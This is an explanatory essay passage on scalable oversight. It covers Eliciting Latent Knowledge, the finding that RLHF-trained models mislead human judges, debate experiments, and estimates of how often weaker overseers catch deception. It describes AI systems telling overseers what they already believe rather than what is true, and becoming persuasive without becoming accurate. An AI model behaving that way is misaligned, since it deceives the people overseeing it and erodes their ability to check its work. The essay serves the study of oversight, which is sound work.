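There is no proof checker for most important questions about AI systems. Suppose an AI designs a plan for running a city's power grid. Software may be able to prove that no cable overloads in a mathematical model of the grid, but it can't prove that the model includes everything that could go wrong. Park notes that when a bridge collapses, investigators need to know what the model left out. Checking whether a plan is good is even harder, since people disagree about what "good" means.

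The AI system might know about a danger that its overseers have missed, but it might not tell them the truth if they ask. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief fools the camera, the picture looks normal, even though the AI's internal calculations may represent the theft.

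The owners want to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers when they know the truth. But the AI could earn those rewards either by reporting what its own calculations represent about the vault or by working out and reporting what a person looking at the camera would believe. The two answers differ when people are mistaken, and in those cases people can't recognise the correct one.

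Suppose the trader trains a system to say which of two piles of nuts is larger and rewards it whenever it agrees with her own estimate. With piles of one and two nuts, she is always right, so truthful answers and answers that copy her estimate earn the same reward.

With piles of seven and eight, she is right only 73 percent of the time, so a truthful system would match her answer and be rewarded only that often. If her errors were pure chance, no system could do better. But suppose 30 percent of the variance in her errors comes from how the nuts are arranged, and the system can see the arrangement. By predicting which pile will look larger to her, it could match her answer about 77 percent of the time, so training would slightly favour a system that tells her what she already believes over a truthful one.

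Training a language model on people's judgements can make those judgements less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models before and after training on human feedback. People who had a few minutes to judge each answer accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming tasks. The models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. This doesn't show that they knew the right answers and withheld them.

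The trader can avoid the problem by asking the system to pair the nuts while she watches instead of asking for its opinion. This works because she understands what a leftover nut means. If a plan's danger depends on a concept she lacks, she may not know what to ask the system to show her. She may also have no belief about the danger, only a general impression that the plan is fine, so the system could copy only that impression.

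### Weaker judges and stronger systems

A second AI system may help people ask for the right evidence by looking for flaws in the first system's answer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. If one system wrongly says two piles of nuts are equal, the other only has to point to the nut left over when the piles are paired off.

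Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76 percent with the debate and 48 percent without help.

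In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate with people who already had strong opinions. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking to either two AI advisors on opposite sides or a single advisor. They were about 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with two advisors.

Debate may work less well when the judge or overseer is much weaker than the system. For *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 Elo points weaker overall than the system, allowing for a chain of overseers of increasing strength, each checking the next. A chess player 400 points weaker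 than their opponent would expect to score about 9 percent.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| A simulated war game | 9.4% |

These are projections from a fitted model, and better methods could raise them. But debate did much better than the other games, perhaps because the weaker side can attack an opponent's claims and doesn't have to find the problem alone.

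None of these experiments really tests the effect of a missing concept. Khan's judges hadn't read the story, but they would have understood it if they had. They were more like the Pirahã participants who couldn't see the spools than like someone who had never learned what a total is. A genuine quotation could settle a disagreement because the judges knew what its words meant.

Chess would allow a better test, because researchers have already extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero. Club players could judge debates about which of two moves is better, in positions where AlphaZero's choice depends on one of these concepts. Half of the players would first take lessons on the concept, and the rest would spend the same time on ordinary chess puzzles. As in the teaching experiment proposed earlier, some of the surprising moves would be mistakes. If both groups judged equally well after hearing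 the debates, the debaters would have put the disagreement in terms the players already knew. If only the players who took the lessons did well, people would need to learn a system's concepts before they could judge arguments that depend on them.
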